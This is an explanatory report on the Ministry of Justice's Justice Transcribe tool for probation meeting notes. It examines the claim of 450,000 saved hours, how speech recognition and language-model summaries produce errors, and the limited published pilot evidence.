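# Justice Transcribe and the estimate that it could save probation staff 450,000 hours a year

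## The 450,000-hour estimate and the service it concerns

On 14 October 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK government spending for Parliament, published a case study of Justice Transcribe. This AI tool records, transcribes and summarises meetings between probation staff and the people they supervise in England and Wales. Those people are serving sentences outside prison, and some have been released from prison with part of their sentence still to run. According to *England*, a Scottish Legal News report on the case study published the same day, the tool could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year. Staff also reported spending less time on notes, keeping better records and engaging more effectively with people during meetings.

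The 450,000 hours are an estimate of what the tool could save, but the headline of that news report left out "could", reading that the tool "saves probation officers time". The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) had given the same number four months earlier as a modelled forecast for one group of probation staff, and described it as "not a measure of observed time saved".

The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* (2026), the October document, is a practical case study for civil servants and public sector leaders, and the first in a planned series on how public bodies have raised their productivity. Its stated aim is to pass on lessons about decisions, governance, testing, implementation and evaluation. It sets out five steps: identify opportunities for improvement, develop solutions that meet operational needs, implement change at scale, realise and sustain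 the benefits, and embed the improvements in everyday operations. It is lighter than the NAO's best-known publications, the value-for-money reports, in which the NAO examines what a public body has spent and judges whether the taxpayer got value for it. Readers may give a figure more weight because the NAO published it, but its appearance in a case study like this does not mean the NAO has audited it.

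### Who runs probation, and who audits it

The Ministry of Justice is responsible for the justice system in England and Wales. It spent £17.2 billion in 2025-26, including £7.8 billion on prisons and probation, according to the National Audit Office (NAO) report *Ministry of Justice 2025-26* (2026). HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), which includes the Probation Service, is the ministry's agency for carrying out court sentences. The ministry and HMPPS built Justice Transcribe together, and a team inside HMPPS produced the forecast of 450,000 hours, so the people who estimated the benefit work for one of the organisations that built the tool. The NAO is independent of government, and its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General Gareth Davies, is an officer of the House of Commons.

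The best single account of the probation service is the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), a full value-for-money report published a year before the case study. It records that HMPPS spent £1.45 billion on probation in 2023-24 and was supervising 241,540 people in March 2025. About 167,000 of them were in the community. Most of the others were in prison, where probation staff help to prepare them for release.

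The service had also been through two reorganisations in little more than a decade. In 2014 the ministry split it, giving lower-risk cases to privately led companies and keeping higher-risk ones in a public body. The NAO examined that reform twice and concluded it was poor value for money. In June 2021 HMPPS reunified the service under public control.

### What happens in a supervision meeting

Supervision starts with an induction appointment, which for someone on a community sentence should take place within five working days of sentencing. The officer explains what the sentence requires and how long it will last. The officer then assesses the person's risks and needs, including drug and alcohol use, the likelihood of reoffending and the risk of serious harm to others, using a system called OASys (the Offender Assessment System). For someone leaving prison, staff complete this assessment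 before release. The officer and the supervised person then work out a sentence plan, which is due within 15 working days of the induction.

The officer and the person on probation then meet regularly, at least once a month in the standard model. They review progress since the last meeting, discuss how to deal with any obstacles and check whether the person has kept to the conditions. Between meetings, the officer works with the other agencies involved, such as drug treatment services and the organisers of unpaid work. HMPPS calls this whole process sentence management.

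Official statements often use "probation officer" for more than one grade of staff. Strictly, Probation Officers are a qualified grade who take medium- and high-risk cases after training that lasts up to 27 months. Probation Service Officers are a separate grade who take low- and medium-risk cases. The Ministry of Justice says in its *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a web page on the progress of its AI projects, that over 12,000 "probation officers" have Justice Transcribe. That is more than twice the number of people in the Probation Officer grade in March 2025, so the figure must include other grades.

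In the meeting, officers have to protect the public and also help the person build a life without crime, and these two purposes sometimes conflict. For *A Probation Service fit for the future* (2026), the charity Nacro interviewed 74 people who had been under supervision and concluded from their accounts that rehabilitation can suffer when managing risk takes precedence. If a man mentions that he has started drinking again, his officer has a reason to offer help and also evidence about the risk he poses. How freely he talks presumably depends on how well he knows and trusts the officer, and perhaps on whether the officer is looking at him or at a keyboard.

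### What the written record is for

After the meeting, the officer has to write it up as a case note, an entry in the supervised person's official record. People use these notes to make other decisions, and most of those who later read them were not at the meeting. This record-keeping can still look like mere administration, and ministers tend to describe it that way when they promise to reduce it.

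A probation officer reviews a person's risk assessment throughout the sentence and has to notice changes such as a new partner, a lost tenancy or a pattern of missed appointments that no single meeting would reveal. No officer with dozens of cases can remember all of that. The Ministry of Justice describes timely and accurate record-keeping as "essential to managing risk and supporting rehabilitation".

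There is evidence that this side of the work has been going badly. HM Inspectorate of Probation judged in 2024 that staff had adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28% of the cases it examined, compared with 60% in 2018-19. The National Audit Office, which reports both figures, warns that the inspectorate changed its methods in between. HMPPS's own auditors rated 38% of risk management plans "red" in 2023-24, meaning that they failed to meet good standards in significant areas. One reason was that staff had left out risks specific to the case, such as safeguarding concerns, which should have prompted action if things got worse. These findings concern assessments and plans, and thin case notes are only one possible cause of the problems.

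The record also matters when a case changes hands. One named officer is supposed to supervise a person throughout the sentence, but 9.3% of probation staff left in the year to March 2025, up from 6.2% four years earlier, and the average member of staff was off sick for 13.2 working days. As a result, many people on probation will at some point see an officer they have never met, who knows about them largely from what earlier officers wrote. That officer may also be fairly new to the job, since 38% of Probation Officers had four years' service or less in March 2025.

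Officers also keep track of which absences were acceptable and issue warnings when a person breaks the rules. Someone released from prison has three chances to re-engage with supervision. If they still fail to comply, the officer can start a recall, which sends them back to custody. Someone who keeps breaching a community order goes back before a court, which can impose a new sentence. In either case, the decision depends heavily on the record of who failed to turn up, what reason they gave and what the officer told them would happen next. In March 2025, 13,583 recalled people were in prison. They made up 15% of all prisoners, and their number had grown by 49% since June 2021.

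The importance of these notes strengthens the case for a tool like Justice Transcribe, which could help staff write them fully and on time, but it also increases the harm a wrong note can do.

### A service without enough hours

HMPPS had 5,636 full-time-equivalent Probation Officers in March 2025, which was 79% of its target and 1,479 short. Meanwhile, the share of people supervised in the community whom staff rated as a high or very high risk of serious harm rose from 12% in June 2021 to 22% in December 2024, and only qualified Probation Officers can take those cases. Between January 2022 and April 2024, Probation Officers' workloads averaged 118% on HMPPS's workload tool, where 100% means full capacity.

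HMPPS met seven of its 27 probation targets in 2024-25, compared with eight of 16 in the first nine months after the service was reunified, though the comparison is rough because the lists of targets differ. The missed targets included basic supervision work. HMPPS offered 90% of people at least one in-person appointment each month and completed 87% of sentence plans on time, against a target of 95% for both. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government has conceded that pressure on the service kept staff from delivering the face-to-face supervision it expected.

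The part of the NAO's 2025 report most relevant to the 450,000 hours is about how HMPPS estimates time. In 2022 HMPPS began checking its assumptions about how long probation tasks take, mostly by surveying front-line staff, though it did not always accept their answers. For instance, staff reported that an initial risk assessment and sentence plan took 7.2 hours on average, but HMPPS judged that six should be enough and used that figure. With its reduced timings, it found in 2024 that sentence management needed about 15,700 full-time equivalent staff, so its earlier target of 10,300 was about a third too low. With the timings staff gave, the requirement was nearer 17,200. About 8,300 were in post that April, around half the number needed on either estimate.

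The National Audit Office did not validate the method behind the new timings, and HMPPS describes the resulting staff numbers as indicative. Still, the same agency had unknowingly been out by a third when it estimated the same kind of quantity, time per task multiplied across a national workforce. That doesn't make the Justice Transcribe forecast wrong, but it is a good reason to measure the saving.

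### Why notes

Given a gap that size, HMPPS could try to hire more staff, supervise less, or do the same supervision in less time. It had tried hiring, and met its recruitment targets for trainees up to 2024-25, but it had set those targets below what it thought it needed, partly because it lacked money and training capacity. Trainees also cannot carry a full officer's caseload until they qualify.

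It had also tried reducing supervision. From April 2024, under a scheme called Reset, officers generally stopped contact for the last third of a person's licence period (the time served in the community after prison). From April 2025, under a scheme called Impact, they suspended supervision of some lower-risk people after 16 weeks. HMPPS's data show that workloads fell after Reset, but Probation Officers in ten of the 12 regions were still above full capacity on average. HMPPS did not know how either scheme had affected reoffending or public safety.

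Staff still had plenty of work to do around the supervision itself. HMPPS had planned to improve its computer systems when the service reunited in 2021, but scaled the plans back after funding for the wider programme came in £26 million lower. It acknowledged to the NAO that it tended to respond to each new risk by adding another process. In 2023-24 it counted around 100 new national proposals for changing how probation staff work, and estimated that a practitioner would need a week to read the guidance for them.

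Notes stand out in this workload because every meeting produces one, so saving a few minutes on each would add up quickly, and because an officer can in principle write them faster without seeing anyone less. This is an inference from the situation HMPPS was in, and the Ministry of Justice has given a simpler reason. In its account of the early trials, it said officers often struggle to record complex interactions consistently and on time when workloads are high. It quoted one officer who had seen ten people in a day and, for the first time, finished every note before going home at 8pm. Normally the notes would have taken the whole of the following morning. One pleased user proves little about the tool, but the remark gives a fair idea of the burden. It also suggests that delay could affect the quality of notes, because an officer writing up ten conversations the next morning is working partly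 from memory.

### From a speech to an action plan

The tool's public history begins on 12 February 2025, when Shabana Mahmood, then Justice Secretary, gave a speech on the future of probation. In a statement to Parliament that day, Mahmood (2025) said the Probation Service supervised just over a quarter of a million people. The accompanying press release, the Ministry of Justice's *Probation Service to cut crime by focusing on dangerous offenders*, promised 1,300 new probation officers by March 2026 and new technology to give officers more face-to-face time with the people they supervise. The technology included a single place to find all the information on a person and a trial of a new way to assess risk. For transcription, the ministry committed only to "exploring the potential" of AI that could record supervision conversations and take notes in real time.

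Napo, the probation officers' union, replied the same day with an account of the problem similar to the minister's. In *Lord Chancellor’s speech on the future of the probation service* (2025), it described staff shortages in every region and "dangerously excessive workloads", and called for significant investment in the probation service and its staff.

Also in February 2025, HMPPS set up a programme called Our Future Probation Service to free 25% of the service's capacity by April 2027. The transcription tool became one of its projects, alongside a replacement for OASys and wider use of central offices for administrative tasks. HMPPS had at first hoped to cut workloads by 40%, half through better processes and digital tools and half through policy changes, but by September 2025 it expected much less. The National Audit Office gives figures for sentence management in full-time equivalent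 staff. HMPPS started with a shortfall of 3,150. Sentencing reforms and accompanying measures would add 1,250, other policy decisions would remove 750, and digital and process changes, including Justice Transcribe, would remove 1,700. This would leave a shortfall of about 1,950.

So the transcription tool was never meant to close the gap by itself, and even the whole package of changes would not close it. The NAO also called the estimates of time saved by the digital and process changes uncertain. HMPPS had to move fast, and in June 2025 it set its appetite for risk in the programme at "open", the second highest of five levels. This covered the risk that the expected benefits would not arrive. The NAO criticised HMPPS for not working out what that would mean for front-line services, or how much disruption its staff could take. It also recommended that HMPPS set up a way to check nationally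 whether the changes were reducing workload by the amounts estimated.

The Ministry of Justice published its wider AI policy, the *AI action plan for justice* (2025), on 31 July 2025. The plan covers courts, tribunals, prisons and probation. Its priorities are better governance and infrastructure for AI, targeted uses across the justice system, and investment in people and partners. The ministry calls its method "Scan, Pilot, Scale", which means looking for uses, trying them on a small scale, then spreading the ones that work. The plan's online roadmap puts trials of AI for chat, search and transcription in the first of three years. Transcription for probation comes under an action to use speech and translation AI to relieve front-line staff of administrative work.

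Pilots of transcription for probation officers were already running when the plan came out, according to the trade publication TechInformed. That October, an MP asked how the trials in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales were progressing. In the ministry's written answer, *Probation*, Richards (2025) said the trials were meant to reduce administrative burdens and free staff time for "direct engagement and case management".

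HMPPS extended the tool to all probation officers in February and March 2026. According to the Ministry of Justice, staff used it to summarise over 1.5 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026. The ministry has begun a trial in the courts, where staff use the tool to draft notes of interviews for pre-sentence reports, which help a judge or magistrate choose a sentence. The ministry is also exploring uses in prisons and policing.

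Ministers and officials have consistently said that the time saved is meant for more supervision, more rehabilitation and more attention to dangerous cases. The ministry also needs to save £356 million over the current spending period. The National Audit Office discussed Justice Transcribe again on 3 December 2026, in its annual overview of the department. It cited the tool as an example of the ministry's efforts on productivity, in a passage that begins with those required savings.

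## How a recorded meeting becomes a case note

Two kinds of software turn a recorded supervision meeting into a draft case note. A speech recogniser first produces a word-for-word transcript. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then condenses the transcript into a draft summary, which the officer corrects and saves as a case note. The language model works from the transcript, so if the recogniser drops a word, the officer may have to put it back from memory.

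### The components

The government has described Justice Transcribe only in general terms. *Speech AI*, a Ministry of Justice web page about the pilots, says the tools turn spoken interactions into "structured notes". Another government page, *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription*, mentions speech recognition and natural language processing, a broad term for software that works on human language. Neither page names the speech recogniser or the language model, and the ministry did not name them in its June 2026 data. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for HM Inspectorate of Probation, calls Justice Transcribe an in-house tool. The ministry may still not have made every part of it, because a public body can build its own application around speech and language models rented from a technology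 company.

These details would naturally go in a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's format for explaining to the public how an algorithmic tool works. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the standard. In a snapshot with figures up to mid-September 2026, the Ministry of Justice listed the tool's record as still in progress. The published record may still omit some details, because the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets departments withhold information that could, for example, harm someone's commercial interests.

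The general design is easier to see in Minute, a tool for transcribing meetings across the public sector, built by the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. i.AI's *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* describes the same pairing of a transcription engine and a large language model, and reports pilots with 22 local authorities and some central departments. The team has also published the code and documentation in an open repository, *Minute*, where it names the speech services. Neither i.AI's documentation nor the ministry's descriptions connect Minute with Justice Transcribe. Minute is an example of how such a tool can work, and Justice Transcribe may differ at any of the steps below.

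### Recording

Suppose a man recently released from prison has to stay away from his former partner's flat. His officer asks whether he has been there. The man looks at the floor and says, "I did not go to the flat. My brother went, to get my post."

The recording captures his words and tone of voice, but not him looking at the floor. It would also miss a bruise, a smell of alcohol, or anything he said before or after the recording. Software that works from sound alone cannot include any of this in the draft, so the officer has to add it.

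In a June 2026 press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the government described Justice Transcribe as a tool that "automatically records and transcribes conversations with offenders". This does not mean that every meeting is recorded. The Ministry of Justice says its usage figures cover only the meetings where staff used the tool, not all probation meetings.

Staff can record live in Minute or upload an existing audio or video file, which the software converts into a format that suits the speech service. Minute accepts audio with one channel or several. If each person has a separate microphone and channel, the software can easily tell the voices apart. A single phone or laptop on a desk will usually record both voices in one channel, along with typing and noise from the corridor.

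Sound quality can matter more than the way people speak. The Irish Courts Service tested an AI transcription system on recordings from courthouses around the country, partly because it feared that the system would mistranscribe regional accents and local expressions. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), poor audio was a much bigger problem than accents. The result may not transfer exactly to supervision meetings, where people probably interrupt each other more than in court, but it suggests that probation officers should pay attention to where they place the microphone.

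### Speech recognition

This step converts the audio file into text. Typically, the software divides the sound into very short slices and measures the strength of the different frequencies in each. A neural network trained on many hours of speech then estimates which words are most likely to have produced that pattern. It also uses information about which words tend to follow one another, so it can choose correctly between "their" and "there".

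Because the software relies on likely wording, it will often produce a plausible phrase when the sound is unclear, where a human typist would have written "inaudible". Some recognisers can produce a fluent sentence from silence or background noise. The software may also replace unusual words with common ones that sound similar. In probation, the unusual words could include a drug's street name, the name of a hostel or a new partner's surname, which an officer especially needs to get right. The Irish Courts Service's documents propose giving its system special dictionaries to help with accents and local expressions.

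*Minute* can send recordings to Microsoft's Azure Speech-to-Text or Amazon's AWS Transcribe, and it chooses between them automatically according to the length and quality of the audio. Two meetings held by the same officer on the same day could therefore go through different recognisers with different weaknesses. Even the name of the service does not fully identify the software, because Microsoft's *Use cases for Speech to text* says that customers who transcribe recordings in batches can use either the default model or OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper. It advises them to compare the results for their own purposes. If the ministry named only its supplier, outsiders would still know fairly little about how good the transcripts were likely to be.

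Minute queues each recording for a separate program, which processes it and saves the results to a database. The government says the probation tools, by contrast, offer "real-time transcription". A batch system can use the rest of a sentence to resolve a doubtful word, whereas a live one has to produce words before it has received much of what follows. But with live text, an officer who sees a mistake can ask the person to repeat what they said.

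### The word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate. To calculate it, someone listens to the recording and writes out a correct version, then compares the software's version with it word by word:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. If the software turns "I did not go to the flat" into "I did go to the flat", it has made one deletion in a seven-word sentence, so the word error rate for that sentence is 1/7, or about 14%. If the rest of a 5,000-word meeting is transcribed perfectly, the rate for the whole meeting is 1/5,000, or 0.02%. That would be an extraordinarily good score, but the transcript would still wrongly show the man admitting that he broke a condition of his release.

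Real transcripts contain many more errors than that. The Irish Courts Service reported a word error rate of 2.2%, which would mean 110 errors in a 5,000-word meeting. (TheStory.ie gives the underlying numbers as 585 errors in more than 30,000 words, which is slightly under 2%, so the service may have counted differently.) In England and Wales, the companies that transcribe Crown Court hearings must reach 99.5% accuracy, which allows 25 errors in 5,000 words if accuracy means the share of words without an error. The justice minister Sarah Sackman said the ministry was aiming for a similar level from AI court transcripts, according to Slator's *UK Confirms Trial of AI Transcription in Courts and Doctors Surgeries*. These figures are all for courts, and the ministry's June data include no error rate for Justice Transcribe.

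Most of the errors in a typical transcript do little harm, such as a missing "um" or "a" in place of "the". The word error rate counts each of them the same as a missing "not", so a transcript that leaves out fifty hesitations will score much worse than one that leaves out a single "not", even though the first is the better record of the meeting. An average for the whole meeting also doesn't show that errors tend to cluster where people talk over each other or mumble, as someone may well do during the part they find hardest to talk about.

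### Who said what

The word error rate also doesn't measure whether words are attributed to the right speaker. A separate process called diarisation divides the recording by speaker. A common method is to cut the audio into short segments, calculate a numerical profile of the voice in each, and group segments with similar profiles. The transcript then has labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and a person or other software has to work out which one is the officer.

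Slator, a trade publication on the language industry, reports that Minute labels speakers in this way. The ministry's descriptions of Justice Transcribe do not mention speaker labels. Without labels, a language model would have to infer who was speaking from the conversation. This is often possible when one person asks questions and the other answers, but it is harder when an interpreter or a relative is also in the room.

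Short replies are hard to label because they contain so little of the voice, and two people talking at once may end up under one label. These errors can be serious even when every word is correct. If the man describes an argument with his former partner, the officer might say sympathetically, "I would have been angry." If the software gives that sentence to the man, the transcript contains a statement about his state of mind that he never made. The word error rate is still zero, so engineers use a different measure for this problem, based on how much of the speaking time the software assigns to the wrong person.

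### Drafting the summary

The transcript then goes to a language model with a template, a set of instructions about the headings, content and style of the note. *Minute* comes with templates for Cabinet meetings, planning committees, care assessments and general meetings, and organisations can write their own. Outside providers supply the language models and charge for their use. The repository includes tests of the instructions that Minute sends to the models, but developers have to switch these tests on separately because i.AI does not want to pay for them every time. The ministry says Justice Transcribe "structures" records, but its descriptions do not list the headings.

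A language model writes the summary a small piece at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the instructions, the transcript and what it has already written. The transcript strongly influences the result, but this procedure does not check whether the transcript supports each finished sentence. A developer can add that check as a separate step.

Summarising a 5,000-word meeting in a 300-word note cuts 94% of its length. Leaving something out is an error only if a later reader needed it, which is partly a matter of professional judgement. A template can help by including the same headings every time, such as housing, alcohol or contact with a victim. But a subject without a heading may be left out more easily, and the model may write something under a heading even if nobody discussed that subject.

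Minute corrects grammar and converts tenses, as a human minute-taker would, but even these routine edits can change the meaning. If a woman tells her officer, "I've been using again", converting this to the past tense could produce "She had been using again", which leaves it unclear whether she still is.

A draft note of the man's meeting could contain three types of error. An **omission** leaves out something important, as when the draft covers his job search and housing application but not the flat. A **misattribution** assigns a statement or action to the wrong person, as when the draft records that the man collected his post from the flat, but it was his brother who did. A **fabrication**, often called a hallucination, is text that nothing in the meeting supports, such as a sentence stating that the officer reminded the man of his licence conditions and that he agreed to keep to them.

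Some of these errors are harder to spot than others. A reader who looks for the fabricated reminder in the transcript will not find it. The misattribution is harder to catch because the flat, the post and the visit all appear in the transcript and only the person is wrong. The omission leaves nothing in the note to check, so a reader can discover it only by remembering that the subject came up or by reading the transcript. The misattribution leaves the man accused of something he did not do. The fabricated reminder could also harm him, even if it looks harmless or reassuring, because someone considering whether to send him back to prison might rely on it as proof that he was warned.

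All of these errors can occur when the transcript is perfect, so a low word error rate cannot show that a summary is faithful. The rate only compares the transcript with the recording. A worse transcript does not always lead to a worse summary, either. If the recogniser drops the "not", the transcript reads "I did go to the flat. My brother went, to get my post." The two sentences fit together oddly, and a good language model might infer from the second that the man stayed away. It might also write that he and his brother both went, which is worse than the raw transcript in one respect, because it removes the oddity that could have alerted the officer. Finding out how often each happens requires comparing summaries with the meetings themselves, claim by claim.

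### The officer's review

The officer uses their memory of the meeting to turn the draft into a text they can take responsibility for. The Ministry of Justice describes this stage most clearly for its courts pilot, where the drafts are "for practitioners to review and refine". The same principle applies to probation meetings, where a draft summary becomes a case note only when an officer approves it.

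An officer who checks the draft against the transcript can catch the invented reminder about licence conditions, but not the missing "not", because the transcript omits it too. Only the recording or the officer's memory can correct that. The Irish Courts Service intends to tell its staff and judges not to rely on AI transcripts without checking them against the original audio. Probation officers can do the same only for as long as the ministry keeps the audio. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that the need for checking can in some cases add to a user's administrative work.

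Some tools let users revise a draft by giving further instructions. Slator reports that Minute has a chat function for requesting changes or asking questions about the transcript. An officer could ask for a shorter version or for more detail on housing. But if the language model rewrites the text, sentences the officer has already checked may change as well.

The Ministry of Justice's usage figures do not show what officers do with the draft summaries. In its June data, the ministry counted a meeting as summarised when someone used the tool to generate a summary, whether the officer then saved the draft unchanged, rewrote it completely or threw it away.

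### Saving the note

The probation service keeps its case records in nDelius, a browser-based system that holds information on each person's sentence, including pre-sentence reports and community orders. In its descriptions of Justice Transcribe, the ministry does not say whether the tool sends the approved note to nDelius directly or the officer copies it across. Copying by hand would add a small risk, since an officer with several drafts open could paste one into the wrong person's record.

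By now there may be up to four versions of the meeting: the recording, the transcript, the draft and the case note. Extra versions can create work for other people. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues give the example of Hertfordshire police, who tried using language models to write witness statements. This reduced work for the officers taking the statements but increased it for the force's disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service, who had to disclose every version the officers had produced.

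Once the note is in nDelius, staff can find it with the system's AI search function, which was designed by the company Mixedbread AI and matches meaning as well as exact wording. An officer who takes over the man's case and searches for contact with his former partner might well find the sentence about his visit to the flat, even if it does not contain the word "contact". If the "not" is still missing, the search will return a false statement. No search of the notes will find the subject if the draft left it out and nobody put it back.

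The ministry's analysts also study case notes in bulk. They have developed Laurium, a software package that extracts structured data from free text, and since September 2025 they have used it to study subjects including parental imprisonment and drug recovery wings in prisons. A single wrong note would make little difference to research on that scale, but the same omission across many notes could matter much more. For instance, if a template had no heading for children and officers did not mention them, analysts would undercount the parents in those records.

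## Testing the tool and giving it to all probation officers

The Ministry of Justice gave Justice Transcribe to all probation officers little more than a year after promising to explore AI note-taking. Ministers and officials published little of the evidence behind the decisions they made during that time. The evidence they published was a percentage, two star ratings and some remarks from officers who liked the tool.

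### From two regions to twelve

The 2025 pilots covered Wales and the combined region of Kent, Surrey and Sussex, two of the Probation Service's 12 regions. On 20 October 2025 Richards told Parliament, without giving figures, that early user feedback and evaluations had been positive and that the findings would inform decisions on wider deployment.

The ministry announced an expansion within days. *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations* (So, 2025) reported on 23 October that a thousand probation officers would get the tool. David Lammy, who had succeeded Mahmood as Justice Secretary, said it would cut "burdensome admin" and leave staff more time for monitoring offenders. According to *Ministry of Justice partners with OpenAI to boost AI usage* (2025), Lammy made the announcement at an OpenAI conference, along with a deal to give 2,500 ministry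 staff the company's ChatGPT Enterprise. Although Lammy announced the two together, So describes Justice Transcribe as the ministry's own product.

James McEwen, the chief executive of HMPPS, told the Public Accounts Committee on 1 December that three regions already had the tool and that London was getting it "as we speak" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). At the same hearing, Jim Barton, the official in charge of Our Future Probation Service, said HMPPS had decided on a national rollout after early testing. If Richards's answer was up to date, HMPPS must have made that decision in the six weeks between that answer and the hearing.

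Barton said the developers sat in probation offices, built the tool alongside the officers who would use it, and changed it in response to their feedback. This is good practice, and it probably explains much of the tool's popularity. Barton also said that after testing, HMPPS was "sufficiently comfortable" to go national, but did not say what results had made it comfortable.

Jo Farrar, the ministry's most senior official, also described a visit to Chatham, in Kent, where officers were worried that Farrar would take the tool away and said it was saving them up to a day a week. Farrar called the claim anecdotal. The officers' wish to keep the tool is some evidence that it helped, but the size of the saving is less certain. HMPPS's working assumption is that the tool saves ten minutes a meeting, and at that rate an officer would need about 45 meetings a week to save a working day of seven and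 a half hours.

The national rollout took place in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News. The Ministry of Justice reported in its first release of usage data that staff had summarised over 150,000 meetings with the tool by 12 February. If HMPPS still had the recordings, it could have checked a random sample of a few hundred summaries against them before going further, which would have given it a reasonable estimate of how often the summaries were wrong. The ministry included no such estimate in that release or in its June and August releases.

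The UK government's *Prisons and probation*, a page of its roadmap for digital services, gives a slightly later date for the national launch, April 2026. Perhaps the last offices received the tool then. The roadmap also lists national launches that month for three other probation services, which are for managing people on probation, writing sentence plans and checking in online. Barton had told MPs that HMPPS wanted a series of incremental changes instead of a "big-bang", and Farrar had said that bringing in digital tools early would help staff cope with the rest. Even if HMPPS staggered the four launches by a few weeks, they were close enough together to make it hard to tell which of them had changed anyone's workload. At the same hearing, Adam Bailey, the ministry's director for probation policy, described the same problem with the earlier Reset scheme, whose effect on reoffending is hard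 to separate from that of other schemes running at the time.

The government says there were "no reported incidents" from the four launches. That is reassuring about crashes and lost data, which people notice at once. It is weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, because a false sentence in a case note may go unnoticed, and so unreported, for months until another officer relies on it.

By September 2026 more than 12,000 staff had the tool, so HMPPS no longer had a region without it to use for comparison.

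### The pilot results

On its web page about the pilots, the Ministry of Justice reports an early 75% reduction in note-taking time and an early staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. It says real-world use has "validated" the approach. The ministry published no sample size, comparison group or method with either figure. The government's *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription* repeats both figures and attributes the 75% to "early pilot testing", but also gives no method.

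The ministry did not give a sample size, so the 75% could come from eight officers or eight hundred. It also did not say how long notes took before officers used the tool. A 75% cut saves 15 minutes on a 20-minute note but only three minutes on a four-minute note. The ministry did not explain whether someone timed the officers or asked them to estimate, and people often misjudge how long routine tasks take.

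The measured saving also depends on what counts as note-taking. Suppose an officer used to spend 20 minutes writing up a meeting. With the tool, the officer spends five minutes typing corrections and seven minutes reading the draft against the transcript. Typing time has fallen by 75%, but the whole job, now 12 minutes, has fallen by only 40%. An officer who skips the reading saves the full 75% but may leave a false note on file. The ministry therefore needs to know how carefully officers were checking before it can treat a very large time saving as purely good news.

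A comparison group would have consisted of similar officers working without the tool over the same months. One was needed because HMPPS was changing other things at the time. The Impact scheme, for instance, had changed the mix of people officers were meeting, and so perhaps the length of the notes they had to write. The ministry has not said how it chose the pilot officers. If they volunteered, they may have been unusually keen on new software or unusually far behind with their notes.

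The 75% figure is still plausible. Writing up a conversation from memory is slow and a language model produces a draft in moments, so one would expect a large drop in typing time. But another public body can't use the figure to predict how much time it would save, and the figure doesn't measure accuracy.

The 4.5 is a rating for "usability and effectiveness" on the ministry's page but a "satisfaction score" on the other government page. These are different questions, since an officer could be very satisfied with a tool that is easy to use and still have doubts about the notes. Without the wording of the survey, readers can't tell which question staff answered.

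### The rating inside the app

By 2 June 2026 the Ministry of Justice had far more responses. Users had submitted over 63,000 reviews through the application, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. This time the ministry published the number of reviews and warned that the ratings are voluntary and that readers should not take them as "representative of all users".

The warning matters even with 63,000 reviews, because a larger sample does not correct for who chooses to respond. The reviews average about five for each of the roughly 12,000 users. Staff had summarised over 800,000 meetings by then, so even if nobody reviewed the same meeting twice, about 92% of meetings went unrated. If users would have given those meetings 3.5 on average, the true average for all meetings would be about 3.6. There is no particular reason to think it is that low, but collecting more voluntary reviews would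 not rule it out. The ministry could get a better answer by picking a few hundred users at random and following up until nearly all had replied.

The average rating also doesn't show how many users were unhappy. If every review had given either five stars or one, an average of 4.7 would mean that 7.5% of them, or about 4,700, gave one star. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but the ministry did not publish it. Low ratings are the most useful for improving the tool, particularly if they cluster in one region or type of meeting. The ministry says it uses the feedback to improve the service. It published no updated rating in its August data.

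Both ratings come from staff, who can judge whether the tool is pleasant to use and whether they get home earlier. They are less reliable on errors, since an officer who misses a mistake will rate the summary as if it were correct. Neither rating includes the views of the people the notes describe. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found a similar gap across the justice system, where deployment is "materially outpacing" independent evidence about how AI affects the people the system serves.

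### Choices for a public body

The lessons in the National Audit Office's case study, as Scottish Legal News summarises them, include involving front-line staff, testing a tool before deploying it widely, and using feedback so that the productivity benefits last. The advice is sensible, though it comes from a single project that its owners regard as a success. The case can show how the ministry worked, but not whether a project that ignored the advice would have failed.

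One decision is whether to build the tool or buy it. Building in-house made it easy for the ministry to put developers in probation offices and change the software as officers complained about it. A supplier could do the same, but might charge for each change or prioritise features that suit its other customers. But a department that builds a tool has to keep a capable team for as long as staff depend on it. It also judges its own work. The ministry can hold the companies that transcribe Crown Court hearings to the accuracy standard in their contract, but nobody outside the ministry can hold it to a standard for Justice Transcribe unless it sets one and publishes the results. A body with a small technical team could instead adapt Minute, the government's open-source transcription tool.

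Enthusiasts are the natural choice for the first few weeks of testing, because they put up with faults and report them in detail, but they are a poor guide to how a tool will work for everyone else. Before a national decision, a pilot needs reluctant users and difficult meetings: people with strong accents or speech impairments, meetings through an interpreter, noisy rooms, and people in distress. Wales offered a chance to test the tool in meetings held wholly or partly in Welsh. London, where Probation Officers' workloads had averaged 126% of capacity, was a good place to find out whether very busy staff check their drafts. The ministry did not break its pilot results down by region, language or type of meeting.

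The organisation should also decide in advance what result would make it stop. Without a threshold, almost any result can seem good enough to people who have worked hard on a project and badly need it to succeed. For Justice Transcribe, HMPPS might have said that it would pause if more than a stated share of sampled notes misreported a risk or a licence condition, or if the total time per note, including checking, did not fall. At the December hearing, Barton defended the programme's "open" appetite for risk, saying that a more cautious setting would have limited HMPPS to measures with little potential benefit, and added that being open to radical ideas was different from being casual about putting them into practice. That distinction is fair, and a stopping rule is one way to act on it.

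The right time to set the rule is before the pilot starts. The officers in Chatham were afraid of losing the tool while it was still on trial, and it would be much harder to withdraw it from 12,000 people who have reorganised their work around it.

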